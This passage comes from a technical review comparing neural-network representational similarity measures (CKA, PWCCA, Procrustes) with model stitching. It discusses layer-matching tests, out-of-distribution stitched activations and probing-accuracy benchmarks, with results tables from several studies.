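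Joins at the first few layers worked well. After ordinary fine-tuning in the second stage, joins at the deeper layers of the encoder (the part of the network that extracts features) kept only about 30% of the original score. They kept about 90% with two training methods that discourage changes to important weights. With all three methods, joins then failed abruptly at one late layer. For one of the weight-protecting methods, a join just before that layer still labelled people and bicycles correctly, but a join one layer later labelled them as background. The features for the old classes had survived, but the network had learned to use them to predict something else.

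Retraining only the decoder, the later layers that turn features into labels, on all classes gives a rough idea of how much survived fine-tuning. The overlap score over all classes was 9.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 27.9% after the decoder was retrained, compared with 53.8% for a network that had learned every class together from the start. Part of the apparent forgetting was therefore a mismatch that retraining the decoder could correct, and part was a shortage of useful features. Accuracy on the old task cannot separate the two, so Mirzadeh and colleagues' result alone doesn't establish that CKA was wrong.

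### High CKA with a failed stitch

To show directly that function can be lost while the score stays high, an experiment would need high CKA between two layers, a trained stitching layer between them, and a large penalty. Each experiment above lacks at least one of these. Ding and colleagues used a probe instead of a stitching layer, Mirzadeh and colleagues did not stitch, and Kalb and Beyerer joined networks without a map. Rai and Ganguly's experiment on jet classifiers comes closest, with a trained linear map and a CKA of 0.93 at the fifth layer, but the loss of function appeared only in a measure that emphasizes rare errors.

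Athanasiadis and colleagues compared CKA with stitching more directly in 2025, on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet. CKA could differ substantially from the functional similarity indicated by stitching when both were computed on the synthetic images described in the previous section. They also point out that a CKA value has no intuitive meaning, which makes it hard to decide when a value is high enough to conflict with a poor stitching result.

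Examples are scarce partly because stitches between networks trained on the same task seldom fail. Csiszárik and colleagues varied the optimiser and removed batch normalisation, and they could still match every pair of networks with the same architecture that they tried. A stitch usually fails only when the source lacks something the receiver needs, and most studies pair networks that have both learned the task well. Experimenters could create a deficient source from any network by deleting small components from a middle layer, then train a stitching layer from it to the intact later layers, and they could calculate the CKA in advance.

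## Tests with a known answer: finding the corresponding layer

When a similarity score and a stitch disagree, it is hard to tell which is misleading, because nobody knows how similar the two layers really are. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test with an expected answer. It uses two networks that differ only in their random seed. Each layer of one network should be most similar to the layer in the same position in the other. A measure's accuracy is the share of layers for which it picks that match.

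The test used ten copies of a 10-layer convolutional network, all trained on CIFAR-10, and compared every pair. It left out the output layer, so guessing among the remaining nine layers would find the corresponding one 11.1% of the time.

| Measure | Corresponding layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA (mean correlation) | 1.4% |
| SVCCA (mean correlation) | 9.9% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Share of variance explained by linear regression | 45.4% |
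| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

None of the variance cut-offs tested for SVCCA revealed the order of the layers. Mean CCA did much worse than chance, so it must have consistently given the wrong layers higher scores than the corresponding one.

### The same test for stitching

Balogh and Jelasity (2024) applied the test to stitching in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10, then compared the eight residual blocks of the ResNets and the twelve blocks of the transformers.

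They also added an easier test, in which each layer of a network should be more similar to itself than to any other layer of that network. Stitching tests this by joining a network to itself. For example, feeding block 3's output to the layers after block 5 skips blocks 4 and 5, while feeding block 5's output to the layers after block 3 runs them twice.

The researchers initialized each stitching layer with the direct matching solution, fitted on 100 images. For task loss matching, they then trained the layer on the true labels for 30 passes through the data. They scored direct matching by the stitched network's accuracy and by the remaining distance between the stitching layer's output and the receiver's own activations.

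| Measure | Between ResNets | Between ViTs | Within a ResNet | Within a ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 96.11% | 34.81% | 100% | 100% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 92.50% | 25.19% | 100% | 100% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 66.39% | 11.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Task loss matching | 35.28% | 10.00% | 63.75% | 24.17% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 19.17% | 18.33% | 100% | 100% |
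| PWCCA | 12.50% | 8.33% | 100% | 100% |
| (Guessing) | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

CKA therefore succeeds on a second architecture as well as on convolutional networks. PWCCA's scores between networks are exactly one in eight and one in twelve, which is what a measure would score if it chose one fixed layer as the best match every time.

Task loss matching is the only measure that fails the easier test. It identified the layer itself in 51 of 80 cases for the ResNets and 29 of 120 for the transformers. The failure must arise during training, because every stitching layer started from direct matching, which always passes. When a layer is joined to itself, direct matching leaves the activations unchanged, so the map is already perfect before training begins.

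### Activations the receiver has never met

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, had already found that distant layers of small ResNets stitch well if the source layer is the deeper one. They suspected that the stitching layer exploits the receiver, but could not confirm this with their measurements. Balogh and Jelasity saw the same pattern. Within a ResNet-18, replacing any earlier block's output with the last block's gave a relative accuracy of 1.00, while replacing the last block's output with the first block's gave only 0.40.

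The strangest result came from feeding the last block's output into the layers that follow the first block. Those layers classified the images as well as before, even though they normally receive fine local detail, most of which the last block's output lacks. The last block's grid of positions is eight times coarser in each direction, so the researchers had to enlarge it, and the late layers of a classifier tend to group images by class.

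Balogh and Jelasity's explanation is that task loss matching produces out-of-distribution activations, which differ from anything the receiver meets in its own network but still lead it to the right class. They tested this with a separate detector for each layer:

1. They recorded the layer's activations for ordinary images and trained a new classifier to name the class of each image from them.
2. They fine-tuned this classifier with activations from a collection of 300,000 random images, so that a quantity called energy became low for familiar activations and high for unfamiliar ones.
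3. They ran the stitched network on ordinary test images and passed the stitching layer's output to the detector.
4. They compared the resulting energies with those for the receiver's own activations.

The energy of an activation vector $z$ is

$$E(z) = -\log \sum_{c} e^{o_c(z)}$$

where $o_c(z)$ is the detector's raw output for class $c$. Strong evidence for any class makes the energy low. The comparison in the last step gives an AUC, here the probability that a random stitched activation has higher energy than a random genuine one. A value of 0.5 means that the detector cannot tell them apart, and 1 means that it separates them completely. All the test images are ordinary, so any difference comes from the stitch.

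The table shows some of their results for task loss matching within a ResNet-18.

| Block that supplies the activations | Block whose output they replace | Relative accuracy | Detector AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.98 |

When block 8 replaces block 1, the stitched network loses no accuracy, although the detector flags every activation as foreign. Even the stitch from block 6 to itself moved far from its perfect starting point. An AUC of 0.10 also indicates a difference, because the stitched activations usually had lower energy than genuine ones. The last row shows that unfamiliar activations don't guarantee a good stitch.

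The same held for the transformers and for stitches between networks. Task loss matching mostly produced out-of-distribution activations, except when it joined an early layer to itself or to its counterpart. Direct matching gave high accuracy mainly when its output was in-distribution, and low accuracy otherwise.

Resizing the grid of positions is not the cause. The transformers need no resizing, and Balogh and Jelasity also built a ResNet whose layers all have the same grid size. Task loss matching could still join that ResNet's distant layers, and the activations were again out-of-distribution.

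### Unequal evidence from success and failure

A stitch that fails after task loss matching is still good evidence of a difference, because the stitching layer could have used any activations that worked, including ones the receiving network does not normally produce. However, training may have missed a better map.

Successful stitching is weaker evidence of similarity. It shows that the source contains enough information about the class and that the receiver can be made to use this information, perhaps in a way the receiver never does in its own network. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) adds that a stitching layer can use directions in the source that don't affect the source network's own behaviour. The two networks may then rely on quite different information.

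This applies to several of the stitches described earlier that worked well despite low CKA, including those of Bansal and colleagues between SimCLR and supervised networks. They compared layers in the same position. For such layers in ResNets, Balogh and Jelasity found that the early blocks were largely free of the problem but the late ones were not. Nobody has run such detectors on the SimCLR stitches, so some of the agreement in their later layers could come from this problem.

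But a receiver can work normally even when its activations are out of distribution. In the shared-signal example from the theory section, the best map sets the nuisance neuron to zero, while its normal value in the receiver is +10 or −10. A detector could easily learn to spot the zeros, even though the receiver ignores that neuron and works as usual.

Balogh and Jelasity's detectors are separate networks, so they can show that activations are unusual for a layer, but not that the receiver processes them unusually. When block 6 is joined to itself, the unusual activations are plausibly harmless, since training may have altered directions that the later layers barely use. That explanation is much less plausible when block 8 is used in place of block 1.

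### Problems with the expected answer

The layer-identification test assumes that one layer is the best match, but several layers can work equally well as sources. If blocks 3 and 4 both contain all the information a receiver needs, they should get equal stitching scores, and the test will count this as a failure about half the time.

The published grid of relative accuracies for the ResNet-18 has many such ties. To two decimal places, every block joined to itself scores 1.00, and no other block beats it. Block 8, as a source, scores 1.00 with all eight possible receivers. The winner therefore depends on differences of less than 0.01 in relative accuracy. At the network's average accuracy of 93.57%, a difference of 0.005 is about 47 of the 10,000 test images. Task loss matching thus does poorly within networks partly because the test ranks scores that are almost equal. It is still not a good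 similarity measure, because it cannot rank eight layers that all get the top score. But this fault is less alarming than rating other layers as clearly more similar to a layer than the layer itself.

Direct matching gives a rough estimate of how much the choice of score matters. Between ResNets, it finds the corresponding layer in 92.50% of cases when scored by distance and 66.39% when scored by accuracy. The stitching layers are identical, so this drop is due entirely to the score. Training on the task lowers the result further, to 35.28%. A little under half of the total drop therefore occurs before any training on the task, so out-of-distribution activations caused by that training cannot explain that part. For the transformers, almost all of the drop, from 25.19% to 11.85%, comes from the change of score.

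The test also assumes that layers in the same position do the same job. This is safe within one network, but two networks trained from different seeds could carry out the same step at slightly different depths. CKA's near-perfect results suggest that this rarely happens in these convolutional networks, at least for the high-variance directions that dominate CKA.

A measure can also pass the test and still miss important differences. A method that ignored the activations and read off each layer's number would score 100%. To pass, a measure has to respond more to depth than to the random seed, which CKA does. It doesn't have to detect the loss of low-variance information, and CKA failed to detect this when Ding and colleagues deleted the low-variance components of a BERT layer.

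### Transformers

No measure was good at finding the corresponding layer between vision transformers. CKA found it 34.81% of the time, about four times the rate for guessing, and stitching was barely better than guessing however the researchers fitted it. One possible reason is that each transformer block adds its result to a running total of fixed width, so neighbouring blocks may have very similar activations, and the test counts a match that is off by one block as a complete failure.

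This cannot be the full explanation, because Kornblith and colleagues had much better results with transformers trained to translate English into German. They compared the encoder's 12 sublayers, which alternate between attention and feed-forward steps, at four points within each sublayer. Immediately after the attention or feed-forward step, PWCCA found the corresponding sublayer 96.1% of the time and linear CKA 86.0%. After the result was added to the running total, the figures were 87.0% and 73.6%. PWCCA, which was no better than guessing on convolutional networks, beat linear CKA at three of the four points. The ranking of measures therefore depends on the type of network and on where in the layer the activations are recorded, so rankings from ResNets don't necessarily apply to language models.

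In language models too, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) report better layer matching than with CKA or SVCCA, using the method in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*. For each layer, they build a dictionary of activations, adding a new one whenever the existing entries cannot reconstruct it well. Each entry is labelled with the piece of text and the token that produced it. The similarity of two layers is the number of labels their dictionaries share, divided by the number that appear in either. This measure doesn't require aligning the two sets of neurons, but like CKA, it doesn't test whether one layer can replace the other.

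*Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) repeats the test on ten Tiny-10 networks. Besides the share of correct matches, it calculates the average similarity of layers one position apart, two apart, and so on. This is less strict than counting only correct matches, and would distinguish a measure that often picks the neighbouring layer from one that picks layers at random.

### Direct matching and functional latent alignment

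Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching as a compromise between geometry and function. It passes the test within networks, and when it succeeds, it mostly keeps the receiver's activations in-distribution. It also did consistently well in their separate comparisons with probing accuracy.

Direct matching can fail between layers that task loss matching joins well, as it did in Csiszárik and colleagues' ResNet-20s. A bad stitch from direct matching is therefore weak evidence of difference, though a good one is strong evidence of similarity. The reverse is true of task loss matching, so a researcher can learn more by running both. If direct matching fails and task loss matching succeeds, it remains unclear whether the layers are similar.

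Athanasiadis and colleagues proposed a method for this middle ground, called functional latent alignment. It trains the stitching layer to reproduce the receiver's activations at the join and at the layers that follow, up to the one before the output layer. Let $z_l$ be the activations at layer $l$ of the receiver's original network and $\hat z_l$ those at the same layer of the stitched network. With the join at layer $j$ and the output at layer $k$, the method minimises the average over the inputs of

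$$\sum_{l=j}^{k-1} C_l\, \frac{\lVert \hat z_l - z_l \rVert}{\lVert z_l \rVert}$$

The weights $C_l$ add up to 1 and are equal by default. The first term alone is direct matching, apart from the scaling. The method uses neither the labels nor the receiver's final output.

The later terms measure how much unusual activations affect the receiver's later layers. In the shared-signal example, setting the nuisance neuron to zero gives a relative error of $10/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.995, at the join, but the error is zero at every later layer because the receiver does not use that neuron. An activation that led to the right class through abnormal activations in the intermediate layers would cause errors at those layers.

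Athanasiadis and colleagues tested the method with another kind of known answer. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images in which the colour of an added pixel gave away the class. The network relied on the pixel and did only slightly better than chance on ordinary images, so it should score as dissimilar when stitched to a receiver trained on ordinary images. For comparison, they also used three other sources: the receiver's own early layers, a network with another seed and a SimCLR network. They measured how closely the stitched network's class probabilities agreed with those of the receiver's original network, rather than the stitched network's accuracy.

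Functional latent alignment did not pass this test by itself. When the stitching layer was trained on regular images, every method, including direct matching, reported high agreement in the deep layers, even for the network that relied on the pixel. When the layer was instead trained on synthetic images matched to the source's activations, as in the paper's comparison of robust and ordinary networks, agreement for the pixel network fell quickly to chance with functional latent alignment, direct matching, and task loss matching towards the receiver's outputs.

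Task loss matching with true labels still gave high agreement, because the labels contain no information about how the receiver responds to the synthetic images. The choice between true labels and the receiver's outputs made little difference to Csiszárik and colleagues' results, but it determines the outcome here.

In a second test, the images used for stitching contained pixels that indicated the class. The source network had learned ten ImageNet classes and the receiver had learned CIFAR-10, both without these pixels, so any use of them had to come from the stitching layer. With regular training, all the methods used the pixels. The synthetic images greatly reduced this effect and often almost eliminated it.

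On ResNet-18, functional latent alignment gave higher agreement than direct matching and relied about as little on the new clue. On a small vision transformer, direct matching relied on the clue much less than functional latent alignment did. Task loss matching towards the receiver's outputs generally gave the highest agreement on transformers but relied more on the clue. It also failed a simpler check, in which a larger vision transformer supplied activations to its own later layers and the stitching layer only had to leave them unchanged. Athanasiadis and colleagues do not call any method best overall, and they acknowledge that without an independent standard of functional similarity, such tests depend on intuitions about what the right answer should be.

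## Benchmarks that compare scores with probing accuracy and robustness

Layer matching treats layers at the same position as the correct match, which is only an assumption when the two networks come from different seeds. Ding and colleagues instead chose performance as the standard because researchers can measure it. A good similarity measure should then assign a large distance to two representations that lead to different accuracy on some task.

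These benchmarks test whether a similarity measure is sensitive and specific. A measure is sensitive if its value changes when a representation changes in a way that affects performance, and specific if its value stays much the same when the change does not affect performance.

### The seed test

Ding and colleagues first tested specificity informally, assuming that the random seed is unimportant. They took five pairs of BERT base models, with the two models in each pair pre-trained using different seeds, and measured the distance from every layer of one model to every layer of both. A specific measure should place layer 7 of one model closer to layer 7 of the other than to distant layers of its own model.

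Under PWCCA, layer 7 was farther from layer 7 of a model trained with a different random seed than from any other layer in its own model. Under CKA, the other model's layer 7 was closer to it than layers 4 and 10 of its own model were. Procrustes distance fell in between, and the distance between two layers of the same model exceeded the distance between seeds only when the layers were four or five positions apart.

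PWCCA therefore failed this test, while CKA failed the corresponding sensitivity test because it barely changed when small principal components were removed. But both tests rely on intuition, and the seed might matter more than it seems to. In BERT, probing accuracy depends strongly on depth and only weakly on the seed, so a measure that tracks probing accuracy should respond mainly to depth, and to the seed only as much as the seed affects accuracy.

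### Ranking distances against differences in performance

The formal procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a set of representations that differ in depth, seed or some other respect.
2. Measure the performance $f$ of each one, and take the best as the reference, $A$.
3. For every representation $B$ in the set, calculate the difference in performance, $|f(A) - f(B)|$, and the distance $d(A, B)$ according to the measure under test.
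4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two lists.

Suppose the reference is the last layer of a network, with a probing accuracy of 90%. The table compares it with five other representations, using three hypothetical measures.

| Representation | Accuracy | Difference | Measure P | Measure Q | Measure R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same layer, another seed | 89% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
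| Two layers earlier | 85% | 5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Four layers earlier | 80% | 10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Half the components deleted | 75% | 15 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Nearly all components deleted | 62% | 28 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Each column becomes a ranking from 1 to 5. If $\delta_i$ is the gap between a representation's rank by accuracy difference and its rank by distance, and $n$ is the number of representations, then

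$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders.

Measure P swaps two neighbouring representations in the ranking, so Spearman's rho is 0.9 and Kendall's tau is 0.8. Measure Q lacks specificity, because it gives the harmless change of seed the largest distance, which pushes every other representation down one rank. The squared rank differences add up to 20, so rho is 0 and tau is 0.2. Measure R lacks sensitivity, because it hardly changes until nearly all the components are gone, and both correlations are 0.4. This procedure uses only the order of the distances, so a measure whose distances were all close to zero could still get a perfect result.

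### Results on the four benchmarks

Ding and colleagues built four benchmarks covering language and vision, with 30,480 examples in total. Two of them use probing accuracy. The language probes predict the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) or whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI), and the vision probes classify CIFAR-100 images or photographs of house numbers (SVHN).

The other two benchmarks use robustness, which is the whole network's accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs. HANS contains sentence pairs for which a shortcut based on shared words fails. The two "stress tests" involve antonyms and numbers. CIFAR-10C contains CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise. All the values below are Spearman correlations, averaged across layers or corruptions where a benchmark covers several separately.

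| What varies | Representations | Performance | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and depth | 12 layers of 10 BERT base models | SST-2 probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| | | QNLI probe | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| | 14 layers of 5 ResNet-14s | CIFAR-100 probe | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| | | SVHN probe | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| Seed and deleted components | 10 BERT base models at 14 levels of deletion | SST-2 probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
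| Fine-tuning seed | 100 BERT base models | HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | 100 BERT medium models | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| | | Numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Training seed | 100 ResNet-14s | CIFAR-10C | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

There are no PWCCA values for the ResNets because their layers have more neurons than there were inputs. The paper's summary table lists 0.041 for CKA on CIFAR-10C, but the CKA results for the individual corruptions average 0.057, so the columns in that row seem to be out of order.

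On the depth benchmark, CKA narrowly leads and PWCCA comes last, as the seed test suggested. CKA's lead is too small to mean much, and for the ResNets it depends on the statistic. On CIFAR-100, CKA has the higher Spearman's rho, but the Procrustes distance has the higher Kendall's tau (0.376 versus 0.359).

CKA falls behind on deletion, with a correlation of 0.751. It still reaches that level, despite hardly responding to small components, because within a single model the distance from the intact layer grows as more components are deleted, so even a tiny response ranks the layers correctly. The errors come mostly from comparing layers from different models, as with Measure R above, because a damaged layer can be closer to the reference than an intact layer from another seed. PWCCA did best at the last layer, where its correlation was 0.955 and CKA's was 0.766.

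The Procrustes distance ranks first on only one of the six language tests, the antonym test, but it never ranks last. Its average over the six is 0.580, compared with 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA. Ding and colleagues recommend it for this consistency. However, its advantage over CKA depends heavily on the deletion benchmark. Without that benchmark, the averages are 0.523 for Procrustes and 0.518 for CKA.

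No measure does well on the stress tests or on CIFAR-10C. For most layers, the correlations with accuracy on the numerical test were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Across the 19 image corruptions, the correlations for the Procrustes distance ranged from −0.225 for altered contrast to 0.171 for shot noise (random speckling). Ding and colleagues suggest that the results may be weak because accuracy varied less between these networks than it did on HANS, and because it may be harder to account for pre-training and fine-tuning seeds at the same time.

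### Seeds that make a real difference

The HANS benchmark complicates the seed test because it requires a measure to distinguish models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed. Its 100 models are the fine-tuned copies of BERT that Brown and colleagues also compared, and their accuracy on HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. A measure that ignored the seed altogether would put all of them at the same distance from the reference and could not rank them.

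All three measures ranked the models fairly well, even though Ding and colleagues computed the distances from activations on ordinary sentences, not on HANS. Some of the measures' sensitivity to the seed therefore reflects differences in the networks' behavior. However, the earlier test varied the pre-training seed, and the depth benchmark still indicates that PWCCA responds too strongly to that seed.

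The averages hide large differences between layers:

| Layer of BERT base | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.361 | 0.425 | 0.405 | 0.388 |
| 7 | 0.658 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.653 |
| 9 | 0.419 | 0.589 | 0.641 | 0.662 |
| 12 | 0.192 | 0.465 | 0.574 | 0.609 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 | 0.581 |

At layer 7 the choice of measure makes almost no difference. From layer 9 onwards, mean CCA performs best at every layer, followed by PWCCA, Procrustes and CKA. The less heavily a measure weights high-variance directions, the better it performs. A natural explanation is that the differences relevant to HANS lie in low-variance directions of the late layers, although nobody has checked this by removing those directions. By contrast, mean CCA performed worst in Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test.

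To test whether the gaps could be due to chance, Ding and colleagues resampled the 100 models with replacement 2,000 times and repeated the analysis each time. In layers 8 to 12, PWCCA was significantly better than Procrustes, and Procrustes was significantly better than CKA. In earlier layers, the differences were only sometimes significant. They did not run this check on the depth and deletion benchmarks, where many representations come from the same model and so are not independent.

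In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, CKA in the late layers separated the ten best of these models from the ten worst, even though its correlation at the last layer is 0.192. Separating the extremes is much easier than ranking all 100 models by their distance from a single one.

### A rerun with direct matching

Balogh and Jelasity repeated the depth and deletion benchmarks on image classifiers and added direct matching, which they again scored by both accuracy and distance. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on each of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and five of each on ImageNet.

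The depth benchmark is called the specificity test, and the deletion benchmark is called the sensitivity test. The specificity test used every block of every network, while the sensitivity test used only the later blocks, with components deleted step by step until one remained. The table gives Spearman correlations between the similarity scores and differences in probing accuracy.

| Test | Networks | CKA | PWCCA | Procrustes | Direct matching, by accuracy | Direct matching, by distance |
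|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| | CIFAR-10, ViT | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| | SVHN, ResNet | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| | SVHN, ViT | 0.88 | 0.42 | −0.10 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| | ImageNet, ResNet | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.96 | −0.14 |
| | ImageNet, ViT | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Sensitivity | CIFAR-10, ViT | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
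| | SVHN, ViT | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| | ImageNet, ResNet | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| | ImageNet, ViT | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The table omits the sensitivity results for ResNets on CIFAR-10 and SVHN because the paper's appendix repeats some of the underlying numbers for different layers or experiments, probably through copying errors.

CKA does well throughout the specificity test but unevenly in the sensitivity test, while PWCCA does roughly the opposite. This matches the results on BERT. The SVHN transformers are an exception, since PWCCA is the least sensitive measure there.

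The Procrustes distance is less consistent than its reputation suggests. Its correlation reaches 0.99 for ResNets trained on SVHN but is indistinguishable from zero for transformers trained on the same images. Balogh and Jelasity therefore question whether it is the right default. Direct matching scored by accuracy is the only measure that stays above 0.85 in every row, and it has the highest value in four of the six specificity rows.

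Scoring the same maps by distance instead of accuracy can give a very different result. On ImageNet ResNets, the specificity correlation is 0.96 by accuracy and −0.14 by distance. In the layer-matching test between ResNets, however, scoring by distance identified the corresponding layer more often than scoring by accuracy did. Layer matching requires a measure to separate a layer from its neighbours, even if the neighbours are equally useful. The probing benchmarks require it to rank layers by usefulness, and confusing two neighbours lowers the score only slightly. This is also why direct matching scored by accuracy can reach 0.92 on CIFAR-10 transformers, although it was barely better than guessing at finding the corresponding layer.

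Correlations can be high even when the stitches are poor. In the late layers of the ImageNet networks, especially the transformers, similarity between layers of the same network was very low, but the similarities were still in the right order. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that these small networks may have brittle representations because ImageNet is hard for them, and call for further study.

A difference in method may favour CKA over PWCCA and Procrustes. The researchers flattened each image's activations for CKA, but treated every position or token as a separate row for the other two measures. If two convolutional layers had grids of different sizes, the researchers averaged over positions first. The results therefore partly reflect how position was handled, and handling it the same way for all three measures could change their order.

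### Information that the network uses

A probe can find information in a layer that the rest of the network ignores. In *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024) ablated (switched off) groups of neurons to try to separate the information a probe can find from the information the network uses. They compared the resulting change in each similarity measure with the changes in how well a linear classifier could decode the layer and how well the network performed.

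All the similarity measures tested followed decodability more closely than they followed network performance. On average, Procrustes and CKA did better than versions of CCA with regularisation, a penalty that makes its estimates more stable, but their lead was smaller for network performance.

How well a stitch works depends on what the network's later layers use. If scores generally follow decodability better than they follow network performance, a correlation of 0.9 with probing accuracy probably overstates how well a score would predict a stitching penalty. However, ablation differs from stitching because the network has no trained map between the damaged layer and the next one. Its performance can therefore collapse even when a stitching layer could have made up for the missing neurons.

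The ranking of measures also differs from that on the deletion benchmark, where PWCCA did better than CKA. That benchmark removed the smallest components first, and CKA is least able to detect this kind of damage. A measure's rank therefore depends partly on how the experimenter damages the network.

### Limits of accuracy as a standard

Equal accuracy can conceal different behaviour. Two representations that each support 80% accuracy may lead to errors on the same 20% of inputs, or on two separate groups that together make up 40%. The difference in accuracy is zero in both cases, so the procedure penalises a measure that gives a large distance in the second. Klabunde and colleagues add that even close agreement between outputs may only mean that the inputs were easy, and that out-of-distribution inputs tend to reveal more differences, as with the HANS models.

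This is one reason Ding and colleagues don't define the distance between two representations as their difference in accuracy on a few probes. A handful of tasks would miss other differences, while a measure based on the activations might detect some that nobody had thought to test for. So they expect even a good measure to show correlations well below 1 on any single benchmark, because it should respond to every important difference and each benchmark covers only one.

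Using the best representation as the reference reduces the problem of equal accuracy but doesn't remove it. Networks often fail in different ways, so a weak network may be farther from another weak network than from a strong one. The procedure would count two such weak networks as functionally identical if one of them were the reference. Lower accuracy is more likely to accompany greater distance when the reference is the strongest representation. The result still depends on a single representation, which may be unusual. Resampling the HANS models partly checks for this, because about 37% of samples of that size omit the original reference and use another model instead.

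Robustness raises a further difficulty because it is a property of the whole network, while the measures compare one layer at a time. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. They need not differ at every layer, so averaging over 12 layers may penalize a measure for correctly finding no relevant difference in some of them.

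Using probes as the standard also favors measures that resemble probes. CKA and CCA both benefit somewhat, since *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* shows that they average the agreement between linear readouts over many possible tasks. Direct matching scored by accuracy may benefit more, because the best-probing layer of a classifier is usually near the end, and a stitch into a receiver's last layers works much like a probe, as the theory section explained. Direct matching's correlations are high, but a benchmark based on another kind of performance might not reproduce them.

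Neither study ranked task loss matching, the usual form of stitching. Ding and colleagues did not include stitching, and Balogh and Jelasity included only direct matching. Computing time is an obstacle, since Balogh and Jelasity's project already required about 40,000 stitching maps and the equivalent of more than one and a half years on a single graphics processor. In their earlier results with a ResNet-18, the first block was a poor substitute for the last, while the last block worked as a source for every receiver. On the depth benchmark, if the reference is the last block, task loss matching might therefore rank the layers well when the reference is the receiver but produce mostly ties when it is the source.

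## Benchmarks that compare scores with predictions and learned features

The ReSi (representational similarity) benchmark compares networks by their individual predictions as well as their accuracy. It also compares networks that researchers trained to differ in known ways. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *RESI*, used it to test 24 similarity measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. On the graph datasets, the task is to classify each node, such as a paper in a citation network.

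### Two kinds of ground truth

In the first two tests, the ground truth is a difference in predictions. For each combination of architecture and dataset, the researchers trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed. They then compared all 45 pairs in two ways:

- The accuracy test uses the absolute difference in accuracy.
- The output test uses either the share of inputs on which the networks choose different classes, or the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between their class probabilities. This divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

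The result is the Spearman correlation between these differences and the similarity scores, with the sign arranged so that a positive value is good.

For the other four tests, the researchers built the differences in through training or took them from the order of the layers:

- In the random-label test, groups of networks learned from data with different shares of wrong labels, so some had to memorise.
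- In the shortcut test, an extra feature gave away the answer to some groups during training. For images it was a small dot whose colour matched the class always, three-quarters of the time or only by chance.
- In the augmentation test, groups trained on data with different amounts of distortion, such as noise in images, swapped words in text or missing links in graphs.
- In the layer test, layers of one network should become less similar as the distance between them grows.

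The first three of these tests use groups of five networks. If $R$ and $R'$ come from the same group and $R^*$ from another, a good measure $m$ should satisfy

$$m(R, R^*) < m(R, R')$$

The researchers score a measure by using it to rank all pairs of networks from most to least similar, then computing the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The AUPRC is 1 if every same-group pair ranks above every mixed pair. With three groups of five, 30 of the 105 pairs are same-group pairs, so a random order gives about 0.29. With two groups of five, a random order gives about 0.44.

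All the tests except the layer test use only the last hidden layer. The classifier's predictions depend directly on that layer, so the researchers could, for example, use the predictions to check that a network had learned a shortcut.

### No measure wins throughout

The table gives ReSi's results for one network per domain: GraphSAGE on a graph of Flickr images, BERT on film reviews (SST-2), and ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes. The first two tests and the layer test use Spearman correlations, and the others use AUPRC. The output test here uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

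| Test | Domain | CKA | SVCCA | PWCCA | Procrustes | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Graphs | 0.27 | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| | Language | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.33 | −0.14 | −0.38 |
| | Vision | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.02 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Outputs | Graphs | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| | Language | 0.48 | 0.47 | −0.32 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| | Vision | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
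| Random labels | Graphs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
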